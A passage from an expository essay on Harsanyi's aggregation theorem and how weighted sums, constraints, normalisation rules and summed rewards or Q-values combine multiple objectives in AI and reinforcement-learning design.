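
Splitting the task is the best policy in the second column and the worst in the last two. The plain sum of costs is 32 for splitting and 20 for each of the other policies, whatever the order of operations.

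Separate tosses cost 15 in the last column because half the time the same agent does the task twice. To avoid this, the controller has to remember who did it first. Hall and colleagues point out that it needs only the costs each agent has borne so far, not the whole history. They also simulated a transit operator that divides spare buses between a city and a suburb and wants to protect whichever gains less. When the operator judged gains before the fact, the two gained almost equally in a typical week but very unequally when demand in the city was high all week. When it judged realised totals after the fact, it tracked past service and compensated for imbalances, which left much less inequality in both kinds of week.

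### Diamond's coin

The best known objection to Harsanyi's premises is to the requirement that the group's preferences satisfy independence. The economist Peter Diamond raised it in a short 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. In his example, a government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. It can give the good to one of them outright or toss a coin. If it is indifferent about who gets the good, independence requires it to be indifferent between giving it outright and tossing the coin. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. This objection is compatible with Harsanyi's other premises, about the two people's own preferences and Pareto indifference.

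In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) keep continuity and strong Pareto but replace that premise with two conditions, which apply when the group is indifferent between lotteries A and B. The first is that a mixture with probability p of A and 1−p of B is as good as the mixture with the probabilities swapped. The second is that a fair coin toss between A and B is strictly better than either alone if somebody prefers A and somebody else prefers B. Together, these assumptions imply that the group maximises a quadratic function of individuals' expected utilities, which may include squares and products of those utilities as well as linear terms.

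A simple example is the sum of the two expected utilities plus their product. Cooking for certain then scores 1 + 0 = 1, and L scores 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. A toss that gives Bob either a one-third or a two-thirds chance scores 1 + 2/9, or about 1.22.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the axiom keeps its authority when somebody chooses on behalf of others. According to Epstein and Segal, he also argued that giving moral value to artificial randomisation leads to highly counterintuitive policies. They call his arguments cogent but defend the preference for tossing. The quadratic example shows how such policies can arise. Suppose each toss takes time and so reduces the value of the job that follows by a tenth. One toss gives Bob and Alice 0.45 each in expectation and scores about 1.10, so the household still prefers it to cooking for certain. If the coin favours Bob, the household can cook or toss again,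 and another toss scores higher than a dinner for Bob by the same formula. A household that decides afresh each time tosses seven times before it stops, and by then the job is worth only 0.48 to the winner.

A defender of the toss would say that one toss is enough, because Bob has now won fairly. If so, a dinner that Bob wins fairly differs from one he gets through favouritism. This suggests another reply to Diamond, which keeps independence: fairness can be part of how the outcomes are described. L then no longer leads to the same outcomes as favouring Bob or favouring Alice, so independence doesn't require the household to rank it equal to them. The difference may also have practical effects. If the good is an exemption from military service, a fair draw may be better for the morale of those who have to serve.

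The theorem then applies to the richer outcomes. By Pareto indifference, the difference between losing a coin toss and losing to favouritism can affect the household's ranking only if it affects at least one objective. Alice may mind losing to favouritism more. If she doesn't, the designer can add fairness as a separate objective.

This reply weakens the independence axiom, because almost any pattern of choices can satisfy it if any feature of the process may enter the description of an outcome. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which features count. She also has to make the robot record them, because it can't treat a fair win differently unless its state includes whether a toss took place.

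### Scores that rise and fall together

Let M be a coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each objective has an expected score of 1/2, the same as under L, so every weighted sum ranks L and M equally. The last section used these two tosses to show why utilities add up if the household is indifferent between them.

Suppose instead that the two scores are the helpfulness and the safety of an AI assistant's answers, and that nobody can use an answer unless it is both helpful and safe. Under L, every answer is either helpful and unsafe or safe and unhelpful. Under M, half the answers are both helpful and safe. M is clearly better, but a weighted sum can't express this because its expected value depends only on the two average scores, not on how the scores are correlated. The minimum of the expected scores fails for the same reason. The expected minimum does distinguish them, since it is 1/2 for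 M and 0 for L.

In multi-attribute utility theory, the part of decision analysis that deals with outcomes that have several features, the matching condition is additive independence. It requires that preferences over lotteries depend only on the probabilities of each feature taken separately, and not on which features occur together. For someone who satisfies the expected utility axioms, utility is a sum of one function for each feature exactly when this condition holds. When it fails, the simplest repair is a product term:

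u(x, y) = ax + by + cxy

The expected utility of M is (a + b + c)/2 and that of L is (a + b)/2, so M is better when c is positive and L is better when c is negative. Two smoke alarms are an example of the negative case. If one working alarm is enough, being sure that exactly one works is better than having an even chance of both or neither.

The case against additive independence is weaker for two people. If Bob cares only about dinner and Alice only about repairs, neither has any reason to mind whether the other also does well. Someone might still prefer M because it always treats them alike. Someone might also prefer the divided evening to L because, although L gives Bob and Alice an even chance each, the person who arranges the toss knows in advance that exactly one of them will get nothing. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend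 Harsanyi's utilitarian reading of the theorem, but they accept that doubts about the Pareto principle under risk are a weighty objection, as is Diamond's.

However, helpfulness and safety aren't two people, and a designer who wants both in the same answer has a reason to reject Pareto indifference for these two objectives. She can apply a non-linear function to the scores, as some designers of language-model rewards do, or she can add a third objective that scores 1 only when an answer is both helpful and safe. With the third objective, L has expected scores of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and M has (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Pareto indifference no longer requires a tie, and a weighted sum of the three can rank M higher because she has identified the interaction and added it as an objective.

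### Strict priorities and incomplete judgements

A designer may want safety to come first, with helpfulness only as a tie-breaker. Such a designer prefers a safe and helpful answer to a safe but useless one, and prefers either to an unsafe one. Continuity requires some lottery between the best and the worst of these to be exactly as good as the safe but useless answer. But a lottery with any chance of the unsafe answer is worse on safety and so worse overall, while one with no such chance is just the safe and helpful answer, which is better. No probability gives a tie, so strict priority violates continuity.

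A large weight can imitate strict priority when there are few options. If the safety scores of any two options are equal or differ by at least 0.01, and helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1, any safety weight more than 100 times the helpfulness weight gives the same ranking as strict priority. But lotteries over the options can make the difference in safety as small as we like. With a safety weight 1,000 times the helpfulness weight, the assistant would accept an extra 0.0005 probability of an unsafe answer to turn a useless answer into a fully helpful one.

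A weighted sum cannot give lower risk strict priority over helpfulness, but that may be an argument for using one. Two real answers almost never carry exactly the same estimated risk, so under strict priority helpfulness would hardly ever matter, and small errors in the risk estimates would decide most choices.

A designer who wants strict priorities has to give up a single numerical utility, but she can keep much of Harsanyi's approach. For example, McCarthy and colleagues' theorem allows utilities to be lists of numbers in order of priority. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* goes further and assumes none of the expected utility axioms. It allows some goods to be infinitely more valuable than others and some to be incomparable, and comparisons of individual welfare still determine how the group should rank its options.

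A weighted sum also ranks every pair of options, so it can't express a refusal to judge. Danan and colleagues instead use a set of weighted sums. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, point out that the usual Pareto condition gives no guidance when some people think A is better than B and the rest can't compare them. They propose that if nobody finds B at least as good as A, the group shouldn't either. Suppose each person has a set of utility functions, and all these functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way. Then the condition holds exactly when, for any choice of one function from each person's set, some weighted sum of the chosen functions belongs to the group's set. The group therefore can't ignore any combination of the views its members consider possible.

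### Constraints

A constraint is less extreme than a strict priority. The designer sets a minimum for expected safety, say 0.9, and maximizes helpfulness subject to that minimum. Suppose an assistant has a careful policy with a safety of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.4, and a bold policy that scores 0.8 on both. The bold policy fails the constraint, but if the assistant follows each policy half the time, its expected safety is 0.9 and its expected helpfulness rises to 0.6. Under the constraint, the mixture is better than either policy alone, which violates independence, as Diamond's toss does.

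A weighted sum can still fit the constraint if safety counts twice as much as helpfulness, because the careful and bold policies then both score 2.4, as does every mixture of them. Suppose the questions get easier, raising the careful policy's helpfulness to 0.7 and changing nothing else. The half-and-half mixture is still the best one that meets the constraint, but the policies now tie at a weight of 0.5. If the designer keeps the weight of 2, the assistant is always careful and gives up some helpfulness that the constraint would have allowed. If she uses 0.5 on the harder questions, it is always bold and breaks the constraint. The weight equivalent to a constraint depends on the environment, so she can't choose it before she knows what the assistant will face.

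Training methods for constrained language models therefore search for the weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) describes a scheme that several of these methods share. The algorithm subtracts the required minimum from each constrained reward, multiplies the result by a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, and adds it to the other rewards. It alternates between improving the model with the multipliers held fixed and adjusting the multipliers. A multiplier increases if the model falls short of the minimum and decreases, though never below zero, if the model exceeds it.

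At each moment the model maximises a weighted sum, less a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. But the designer chooses the minimum rather than the weight, which training determines. The adjustments can overshoot and circle the solution without settling, and Li and colleagues propose using predicted updates to prevent this.

### Options that no weights select

Suppose the robot loses time when it changes tools, so that dividing the evening scores only (0.4, 0.4). If the weights are non-negative and not both zero, a weighted sum always ranks the divided evening below cooking, repairs or both. The divided evening scores 0.4 times the total of the two weights. Cooking scores Bob's weight and repairs score Alice's, and the larger of these is at least half the total. Yet the divided evening is Pareto optimal among the three options, and a household that wants both Alice and Bob to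 get something has a clear reason to choose it.

Randomising removes much of the problem. The lottery L gives Bob and Alice an expected utility of 0.5 each, so both prefer it to the divided evening. *A fungibility theorem* shows that once mixtures are available, each Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the utilities. If the robot serves the couple for years, it can alternate between cooking and repairs instead of flipping a coin.

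But L improves only the averages. If there is only one evening, L leaves one person with nothing, so the divided evening has the higher expected minimum, 0.4 compared with 0. A patient who undergoes a treatment once is in the same position. There may also be reasons to forbid randomisation, for instance if the designer must be able to predict what the machine will do in each case.

Weights also can't make a particular mixture the only best option. The household ranks L first only if the weights are equal, and then always cooking and always doing repairs tie with it. A learning algorithm that maximises the sum can stop at any of these, so the designer needs another rule to get an even division.

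With unequal weights, the maximum moves to an extreme. Hall and colleagues found the same tendency in a simulation of a server sharing its transmission power among three video streams. When the server maximised the sum of the frame rates, it gave the power to the streams that used it most efficiently and starved the others.

### Choices that are bad for everyone

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, makes the stronger claim that an AI using any rule other than a weighted sum can make a choice that is bad for every member of the population. The claim assumes that every person and the AI satisfy the expected utility axioms, and that everyone prefers the same option in at least one pair. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

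The argument shows that an AI that violates Pareto indifference can also choose against a preference everyone shares. If everyone is indifferent between A and B but the AI strictly prefers B, we can mix a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B, where everyone prefers C to D. Everyone then prefers the first mixture, but if the chance is small enough, the AI still prefers the second. For example, an AI that maximizes the expected minimum chooses the divided evening at (0.4, 0.4) over the toss L, although Bob and Alice both prefer the toss.

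"Bad for everyone" here means worse for everyone in expectation. However the coin lands, one of them gets 0 from L and would have been better off with 0.4. Whether the AI has made a mistake therefore depends on whether we judge its choice before or after the coin toss, and the two sides disagree about which is right.

Some cruder rules make everyone worse off even without a lottery. Hall and colleagues show that an AI that minimises the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, would give two people losses of 3 and 3 rather than 1 and 2.

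The claim also depends on the AI satisfying the expected utility axioms. In a single choice, an AI that maximises an increasing function of everyone's expected utilities, such as the sum plus the product, never picks an option if another is better for everyone. Over several choices, however, it can leave everyone worse off than they could have been. The household that tossed seven times left Bob and Alice with about 0.24 each in expectation, when they could have had 0.45 each after a single toss.

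The post responds to an objection about equality by arguing that equality is good only because people are risk-averse, which their utilities already reflect. This is partly right. Suppose Bob and Alice would each rather have half an evening of the robot's time than a coin flip between a whole evening and nothing. If a whole evening has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, half an evening has utility above 1/2 for both, so a sum with equal weights favours dividing the time. But this only explains a preference for equal amounts of time. No weighted sum of the utilities can satisfy someone who also objects to the utilities themselves being unequal, and the post's only argument against her view rests on premises she already disputes.

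Several commenters made that point more generally. One wrote that we should ask anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion which premise they reject, and added that the post also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. Without that assumption, the AI or anyone else could change the total by creating, removing or altering people. The post accepts the assumption, arguing that an AI whose values changed with the population would be inconsistent over time. Another commenter replied that the possibility of a bad choice isn't decisive without some idea of how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

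A third commenter asked for a guarantee that the AI leaves nobody worse off in expectation than they would be without it. Suppose one agent wants to turn nearly everything into paperclips, another wants staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. An AI that weights their utilities unequally gives everything to one agent and leaves the other with no chance. With equal weights, it is indifferent between doing that and tossing a coin, so only a tie-breaking rule can secure the guarantee. Someone else objected that the guarantee would protect a kidnapper who benefits from keeping a captive.

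## Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem proves that weights exist, but it doesn't determine their values. Adding the utilities as they stand doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because the result depends on how each person's utilities are scaled. Suppose the robot can cook every evening, do repairs every evening, or cook tonight and do repairs from tomorrow. Bob's utilities for these options are 1, 0 and 0.5, and Alice's are 0, 3 and 2.7. The totals are 1, 3 and 3.2, so the robot cooks tonight and does repairs from tomorrow. Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten changes none of his preferences, but the totals become 10, 3 and 7.7, and the robot now cooks every evening.

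An unweighted sum therefore does have weights, because it gives everyone a weight of 1 on whatever scale somebody happened to write down. The theorem doesn't restrict the choice of weights much, because it considers one set of preferences at a time. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, note that a planner could give someone almost no weight for having bad taste, or extra weight for having unusual preferences that need protection. A planner who did either could still satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises.

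### Utility and well-being

One natural proposal is to scale each person's utility so that it measures how well off they are. If Bob's and Alice's utilities measured well-being in a common unit, adding them with equal weights would rank outcomes by total well-being, as utilitarianism does. Harsanyi believed his theorem supported utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the theorem's utilities come from choices under risk and need not measure well-being. Weymark later formalized the objection.

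Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of people whose utility is the square root of their well-being. Such a person is indifferent between 4 units of well-being for certain and an even chance of 16 or 0, because √4 and half of √16 are both 2. She is cautious, but she satisfies the expected utility axioms. If Alice and Bob are both like this, an outcome in which each has 4 units has less total well-being than one in which Alice has 9 and Bob has 0 (8 against 9), but a higher sum of utilities (4 against 3). In this case, summing utilities amounts to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off.

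Weymark also questioned whether the addition means anything. The axioms concern only which lotteries Bob prefers, and the square of his expected utility (if it is never negative) ranks all lotteries in the same order as the expected utility does. If we describe Bob and Alice by these squares, p and q, a household that maximises the sum of their utilities is maximising √p + √q, although nobody's preferences have changed. Fleurbaey and Mongin report his view that the linear form of Harsanyi's formula comes from an arbitrary choice of representation.

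Harsanyi had addressed part of Sen's objection in 1955, before Sen raised it. He likened interpersonal comparisons of utility to probabilities. A person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when her evidence doesn't determine those probabilities. In the same way, he argued, someone who satisfies his premises acts as if she compared one person's gains with another's.

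Börgers and Choo use this idea to infer weights from choices. In the earlier example, the household gives Bob's utility a weight of 2 and Alice's a weight of 1. Alice's scale runs from 0 to 3, so rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 makes her weight 3. The household is then indifferent to a change that lowers Bob's chance of his best plan, rather than his worst, by 0.3 and raises Alice's chance of hers by 0.2. This rate of exchange is a comparison between Bob and Alice, even if the household doesn't think of it that way.

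But a household that gave Bob a weight of 0.001 would also act as if it had compared him with Alice. Harsanyi's reply explains what a weight means, but it doesn't show that any particular weight is right or that the utilities measure well-being. Philosophers still disagree about how the theorem relates to comparisons between people. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, John Broome held that the theorem presupposes these comparisons, Richard Jeffrey held that one can derive them from a fair social ranking, and Jacob Nebel held that neither is true. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Nebel.

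### A utilitarian who faces risk

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen more directly. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, measured without reference to risk. Each person ranks sure outcomes by her own well-being, but her utility may be any increasing function of that well-being, including its square root. Their main assumption is that the utilitarian can extend her ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

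By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, and it must rank sure outcomes by total well-being. Moving one unit of well-being from Alice to Bob leaves the total unchanged, so it must also leave the weighted sum unchanged, which means Bob's weighted gain in utility equals Alice's weighted loss. If the options are varied enough, this holds however well off the two were at the start. A unit of well-being must therefore always add the same amount of weighted utility, whoever receives it and however well off they are. Each person's utility is then her well-being measured with a different unit and zero, so anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's premises also maximises a weighted sum of well-being.

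The square-root case shows how much the main assumption rules out. Moving from 4 units each to 8 for Alice and 0 for Bob keeps total well-being at 8 but lowers the sum of utilities from 4 to about 2.8. No other weights remove the conflict, so a utilitarian who serves such people cannot satisfy both conditions. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Harsanyi could not consistently reject the assumption, because it applies to a utilitarian only the conditions that he applies to everybody. That seems right about Harsanyi, but a critic who thinks it reasonable to be cautious with one's own well-being can conclude instead that utilitarians should give up one of his premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin present the result as an answer to Sen, not as a proof of utilitarianism, and they concede that its weights may be unequal.

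The dispute then depends on whether people should be neutral about risks to their own well-being. Broome finds such neutrality implausible at first sight, since it makes a double-or-nothing bet on all one's well-being as good as refusing the bet. He and the philosopher Hilary Greaves both suggest that well-being may come only in rankings, with no definite amounts until we choose a way to measure it. If so, we can avoid the problem by letting expected utility define the amounts.

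Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out what other measures assume. Health economists sometimes ask how many people with a small benefit would balance one person with a large benefit, which already adds well-being across people. Another method counts the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, which implies that a more sensitive person gains more from the same rise in income.

Sen's objection has less force when an objective doesn't represent a person's interests. A utility function for limiting a taxi's energy use can't misrepresent anyone's well-being, because it isn't meant to measure well-being. The designer still has to decide how much energy is worth a minute's delay.

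### Scaling from worst to best

A normalisation rule fixes the scales before the utilities are added. The best-known rule gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Relative utilitarianism adds these rescaled utilities with equal weights. Bob's utilities for the three plans already run from 0 to 1, and Alice's become 0, 1 and 0.9. The totals are 1, 1 and 1.4, and multiplying either person's original utilities by ten would not change these totals.

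Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive this rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's premises, assuming strong Pareto and independent prospects. They measure the strength of a preference in chances of getting one's best option instead of one's worst. If Bob values one lottery the same as a 0.7 chance of his best plan (with his worst otherwise), and a second the same as a 0.5 chance, he prefers the first with a strength of 0.2. Their impartiality axiom requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries when exactly two people disagree about them and their preferences are equally strong. If Alice prefers the second lottery with a strength of 0.2 and nobody else has a preference, Bob's weight times 0.2 must equal Alice's weight times 0.2, so their weights are equal.

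Karni and Weymark avoid Sen's objection by openly choosing which scale counts. They call their measure a normative judgment and accept that it treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that such a postulate rests on ethical principle rather than scientific proof.

The judgment is easy to dispute. If Alice finds all the plans nearly equal while Bob would be miserable under one of them, the rule scales up her small differences until they count as much as his large ones. This is unavoidable because the rule uses only each person's preferences over lotteries, which don't show whose differences are larger.

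### Which options set the scale

The rule also needs a set of options from which to take the best and the worst. Suppose two objectives give option X utilities of (10, 4), Y (6, 9) and Z (0, 0). Adding a fourth option, W, with utilities of (0, 30), changes the totals.

| Option | Original utilities | Scaled total without W | Scaled total with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10, 4) | 1.44 | 1.13 |
| Y | (6, 9) | 1.60 | 0.90 |
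| Z | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| W | (0, 30) | not available | 1.00 |

Without W, the second objective's best option is Y, so Y wins with 0.6 + 1 against 1 + 4/9 for X. Adding W raises the top of that scale to 30, so Y's 9 counts for only 0.3 and X wins. The original scores for X and Y are the same in both cases, and W is not chosen. Karni and Weymark call this kind of reversal arguably unsatisfactory. They compare it to the Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank, where an extra candidate can also change the order of the others.

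Relative utilitarianism has this problem because it has to escape Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining people's rankings meets a short list of conditions. The group's ranking must be complete and transitive, it must respect unanimous preferences, and there must be no dictator. The group's ranking of the available options also cannot depend on anybody's preferences about unavailable ones, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that Arrow also assumed menu independence, which means that removing an option never changes how the group ranks the rest.

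In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions. They mainly change independence of irrelevant alternatives, dropping the requirement that the group ignore how strong people's preferences are. The weaker version requires only that preferences about redundant options not affect how the group ranks the rest. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. The other axioms include anonymity, under which it doesn't matter who holds which preferences, a weak monotonicity condition and a continuity condition. Börgers and Choo explain that continuity is necessary because without it, a person's weight could depend on how many others share her preferences.

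The abstract also gives a reason for weakening Arrow's condition. If we know only people's preferences, we can't tell whether Bob prefers X to Y more strongly than Alice prefers Y to X without seeing how each of them compares X and Y with other options.

### Two theorems and two scales

Peitler and Schlag stay closer to Arrow and prove two theorems. In both, the group satisfies the expected utility axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity. These conditions cannot hold alongside both independence of irrelevant alternatives and menu independence, but weakening either of those two removes the inconsistency.

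| Scale runs from worst to best of | Condition kept in full | Condition weakened |
|---|---|---|
| The available options | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Menu independence |
| All conceivable options | Menu independence | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |

The weakened condition still applies to "comparable" options. An option is comparable if, for each person, some lottery over the other options is exactly as good. The lottery can differ from person to person, so comparability is broader than redundancy. An option with utilities of (0, 8) would be comparable to X, Y and Z, so adding it could not change their order. W is not comparable, because no lottery over the other three has an expected utility of 30 on the second objective.

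The proof gets equal weights by adding two options, E and F. E is the best option for Bob and the worst for Alice, and F is the reverse. Both fall inside the ranges that the other options already cover, so adding them can't change the ranking of the rest. On the 0-to-1 scales, E is worth 1 to Bob and 0 to Alice, and F is worth 0 to Bob and 1 to Alice. If Bob and Alice exchange preferences, E and F exchange places, so a group that ignores names must be indifferent between them. The weighted sum gives E and F the same total only if the weights are equal.

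In the example with W, scaling to all conceivable options makes X win by 1.13 to 0.90 whether or not W is available. But the result then depends on preferences about W even when nobody can choose it. If the second objective valued W at 9 instead of 30, Y would win even with W unavailable.

It is sometimes right to count preferences about outcomes that are not on offer, as Peitler and Schlag show with an example they credit to Pearce. Four children would get 1,001 toys each under one option and 1,000 under another. A fifth child dies under the first option and is cured under the second. If the scale includes only these two options, each child's preference has a strength of 1, and the rule picks the first option by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes conceivable outcomes in which each of the other children dies, and the second option is worth 0.999 to every child on this wider scale, the second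 option wins by 4.995 to 4.

Peitler and Schlag recommend the wider scale for public policy, where decisions often come one at a time and should be consistent with each other. They recommend scaling to the menu for bargaining and for settings with no natural limit on how good or bad outcomes can be. They exclude from the bargaining menu any option that someone considers worse than no agreement, which provides the guarantee a LessWrong commenter wanted from an AI serving several people.

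Both choices cause problems for a robot that makes many decisions. If it rescales to each evening's options, its weights change over time, and its choices need not fit any single ranking. Somebody who dislikes Y can also keep the robot from choosing it by adding W to the options. If the robot uses all conceivable options, its designer has to decide how terrible an outcome to include, and one that is terrible enough for Bob makes his ordinary preferences count for almost nothing. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can choose the context freely can justify almost any decision.

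### Variance and money as scales

One can also equalise variances instead of ranges, by dividing each utility function by its standard deviation across the options. The rationale is that the variance depends on every option, not only the best and worst, and so measures more fully how much is at stake for each objective. The rule prefers Y to X when the options are X, Y and Z, and it also switches to X when W is added.

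Another weakness of this rule is that the designer must decide how much each option counts in the variance. If she gives every entry on her list equal weight and lists Y six times under slightly different names, X wins narrowly. A rule based on the range avoids this problem, because duplicates never change a range. Designers face the same questions about scale when they normalise rewards in training.

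Money is another common scale. Economists often add up consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay and what they do pay. Peitler and Schlag consider a seller who can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. A single price raises the total surplus from $71,250 to $82,500, so it is better by the usual measure. Each group's surplus can instead be put on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the surplus the group would have if the price fell to the production cost of zero. On this scale, the single price lowers the students' surplus from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equally large, separate prices are therefore better under relative utilitarianism, which gives a dollar of the students' surplus about six times the weight of a dollar of the adults'.

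### Setting a weight

All the derivations of equal weights rely on some form of impartiality between people. D'Aspremont and Mongin, too, have to add an anonymity axiom to get equal weights. Such an axiom is plausible for Alice and Bob, but much less so for a taxi's safety and punctuality. A designer has no reason to rank the taxi's routes the same way if the two goals exchanged places, so she can't appeal to fairness to justify equal weights.

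The taxi's designer has to choose the weights herself by judging how much safety is worth relative to punctuality. Suppose she scales both goals from 0 to 1 and gives safety 50 times the weight of punctuality. The taxi will then accept an extra 0.01 chance of the worst safety outcome instead of the best if this raises its chance of the best punctuality outcome instead of the worst by more than 0.5. She may find that reasonable if the worst safety outcome is a scratched door, but appalling if it is a dead pedestrian. Harsanyi's theorem is equally compatible with a weight of 50 and a weight of 50,000.

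## Adding rewards, adding value functions and combining policies

Harsanyi's theorem sums the value of a single lottery or policy under each objective. Designers may instead add the rewards before training, add value functions that they trained separately, or multiply the action probabilities of separate policies, which adds their logarithms. If the objectives have the same discount factor, adding rewards gives exactly the theorem's sum. The other two methods often do not, even with the right weights.

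### Adding rewards

Suppose Bob and Alice have the same discount factor g, and the robot follows some policy P. Write b0, b1, b2 and so on for the rewards Bob gets at each step, a0, a1, a2 for Alice's, and E for the expectation. With weights w_B and w_A, the weighted sum of the two values is

w_B E[b0 + g b1 + g² b2 + ...] + w_A E[a0 + g a1 + g² a2 + ...]

= E[(w_B b0 + w_A a0) + g (w_B b1 + w_A a1) + g² (w_B b2 + w_A a2) + ...]

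The second line is the value of P under a single reward, w_B times Bob's plus w_A times Alice's. This holds for every policy, so a policy that maximises the summed reward also maximises the weighted sum of the values. The summed reward is Markovian if Bob's and Alice's rewards both are. A designer can also reproduce the theorem's constant c by adding (1−g)c to the reward at every step.

Suppose Bob has the same discount factor as Alice, 0.9. Cooking tonight and doing repairs every evening after is then worth 0.5 to Bob and 2.7 to Alice, or 3.2 in total with equal weights. Adding the rewards first gives 0.5 tonight and 0.3 on each later evening, which is also worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. If the discount factors differ, the second line doesn't follow, because the two rewards at each later step are multiplied by different numbers.

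Because a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, a designer can also change the weights later without evaluating the policy again. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the agent learns the expected discounted total of each reward for every policy it already has. Under new weights, a policy's value is the weighted sum of its totals. In each state, the agent can then take the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies. The resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy, but it may be much worse than the best possible one.

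### Adding optimal values

Many learning algorithms estimate a Q-function, which gives the value of taking an action now and following some policy afterwards. Bob's optimal Q-function is the value to him of an action if the robot makes every later choice in his favour.

Suppose the robot can go left to the kitchen and cook a dinner worth 1 to Bob, or go right to the garage and do a repair worth 1 to Alice. It can also take a middle path to a room where it must choose between a simpler dinner, worth 0.9 to Bob, and a simpler repair, worth 0.9 to Alice. Rewards are not discounted, and Alice's and Bob's are weighted equally.

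| First move | Bob's optimal value | Alice's optimal value | Sum | Best total the robot can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The sum ranks the middle path first, although it is the worst of the three. Bob's 0.9 depends on the robot cooking in the last room, and Alice's depends on it doing the repair there, but it can't do both. Changing the weights doesn't help much. If they add up to 1, the robot takes the middle path whenever Bob's weight is between 0.1 and 0.9, even though that path isn't actually the best for any positive weights.

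Harsanyi's theorem adds the values that a single policy gives to each person, and no policy gives 0.9 to both people, so this example does not contradict the theorem. In general, the sum of the separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum, and the two are equal only if some policy is best for all the objectives.

The error can be worse when the robot can put off its choice. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) consider an agent that can either stay where it is or end the task by reaching one of two goals. If each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, staying put for one step is worth 0.9 under each objective, because each value is calculated as if the agent will go to that objective's goal next. The summed value is 1.8 for staying put and 1 for reaching a goal, so the agent stays put forever and gets no reward. With two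 equal goals, this happens whenever the discount factor is above 1/2. The agent resembles Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't decide between food and water, but breaking ties at random wouldn't help the agent, because waiting scores strictly higher than going to either goal.

### Q-decomposition

An early remedy keeps the separate value functions but changes what they predict. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent reports a Q-value for every action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. The whole agent arrives at an optimal policy for the summed reward if the subagents learn with an algorithm called Sarsa, but generally not if they use the better-known Q-learning.

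After each step, Q-learning and Sarsa both move the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, but they estimate that value differently. In Q-learning, Bob's subagent uses the value of the next action that is best for Bob, while in Sarsa it uses the value of the action that the arbitrator chooses. With Sarsa, if the arbitrator always cooks in the last room of the example, Bob's subagent learns that the middle path is worth 0.9 and Alice's learns that it is worth nothing. The sum is 0.9, so the robot goes left or right.

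Laroche and colleagues give a short proof for the case in which every subagent sees the full state. Let x be the arbitrator's choice in the next state s'. The subagents' targets add up to

(r_B + g Q_B(s', x)) + (r_A + g Q_A(s', x)) = (r_B + r_A) + g (Q_B(s', x) + Q_A(s', x))

where r_B and r_A are the rewards just received. The arbitrator chose x because it has the highest total, so the right-hand side is the ordinary Q-learning target for a single agent with the summed reward. Q-decomposition therefore reaches the same answer as adding the rewards at the start. Its practical advantage is that a subagent can sometimes ignore most of the state, but then the proof no longer applies.

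They tested this on a simplified Pac-Man game, with one learner for each possible piece of fruit and one for each of two ghosts. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding separately optimised values did very badly, because the player got stuck between pieces of fruit. With a factor of 0.4, the same method did best, since heading for the nearest fruit is a decent strategy in this game and a low factor removes the incentive to wait. Learners that followed the arbitrator's choices did almost as well with a factor of 0.9. They also did much better than the learners with a factor of 0.4 when the experimenters added noise to the rewards, because the noise obscured the value of distant fruit for learners with the lower factor.

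### Composing robot skills

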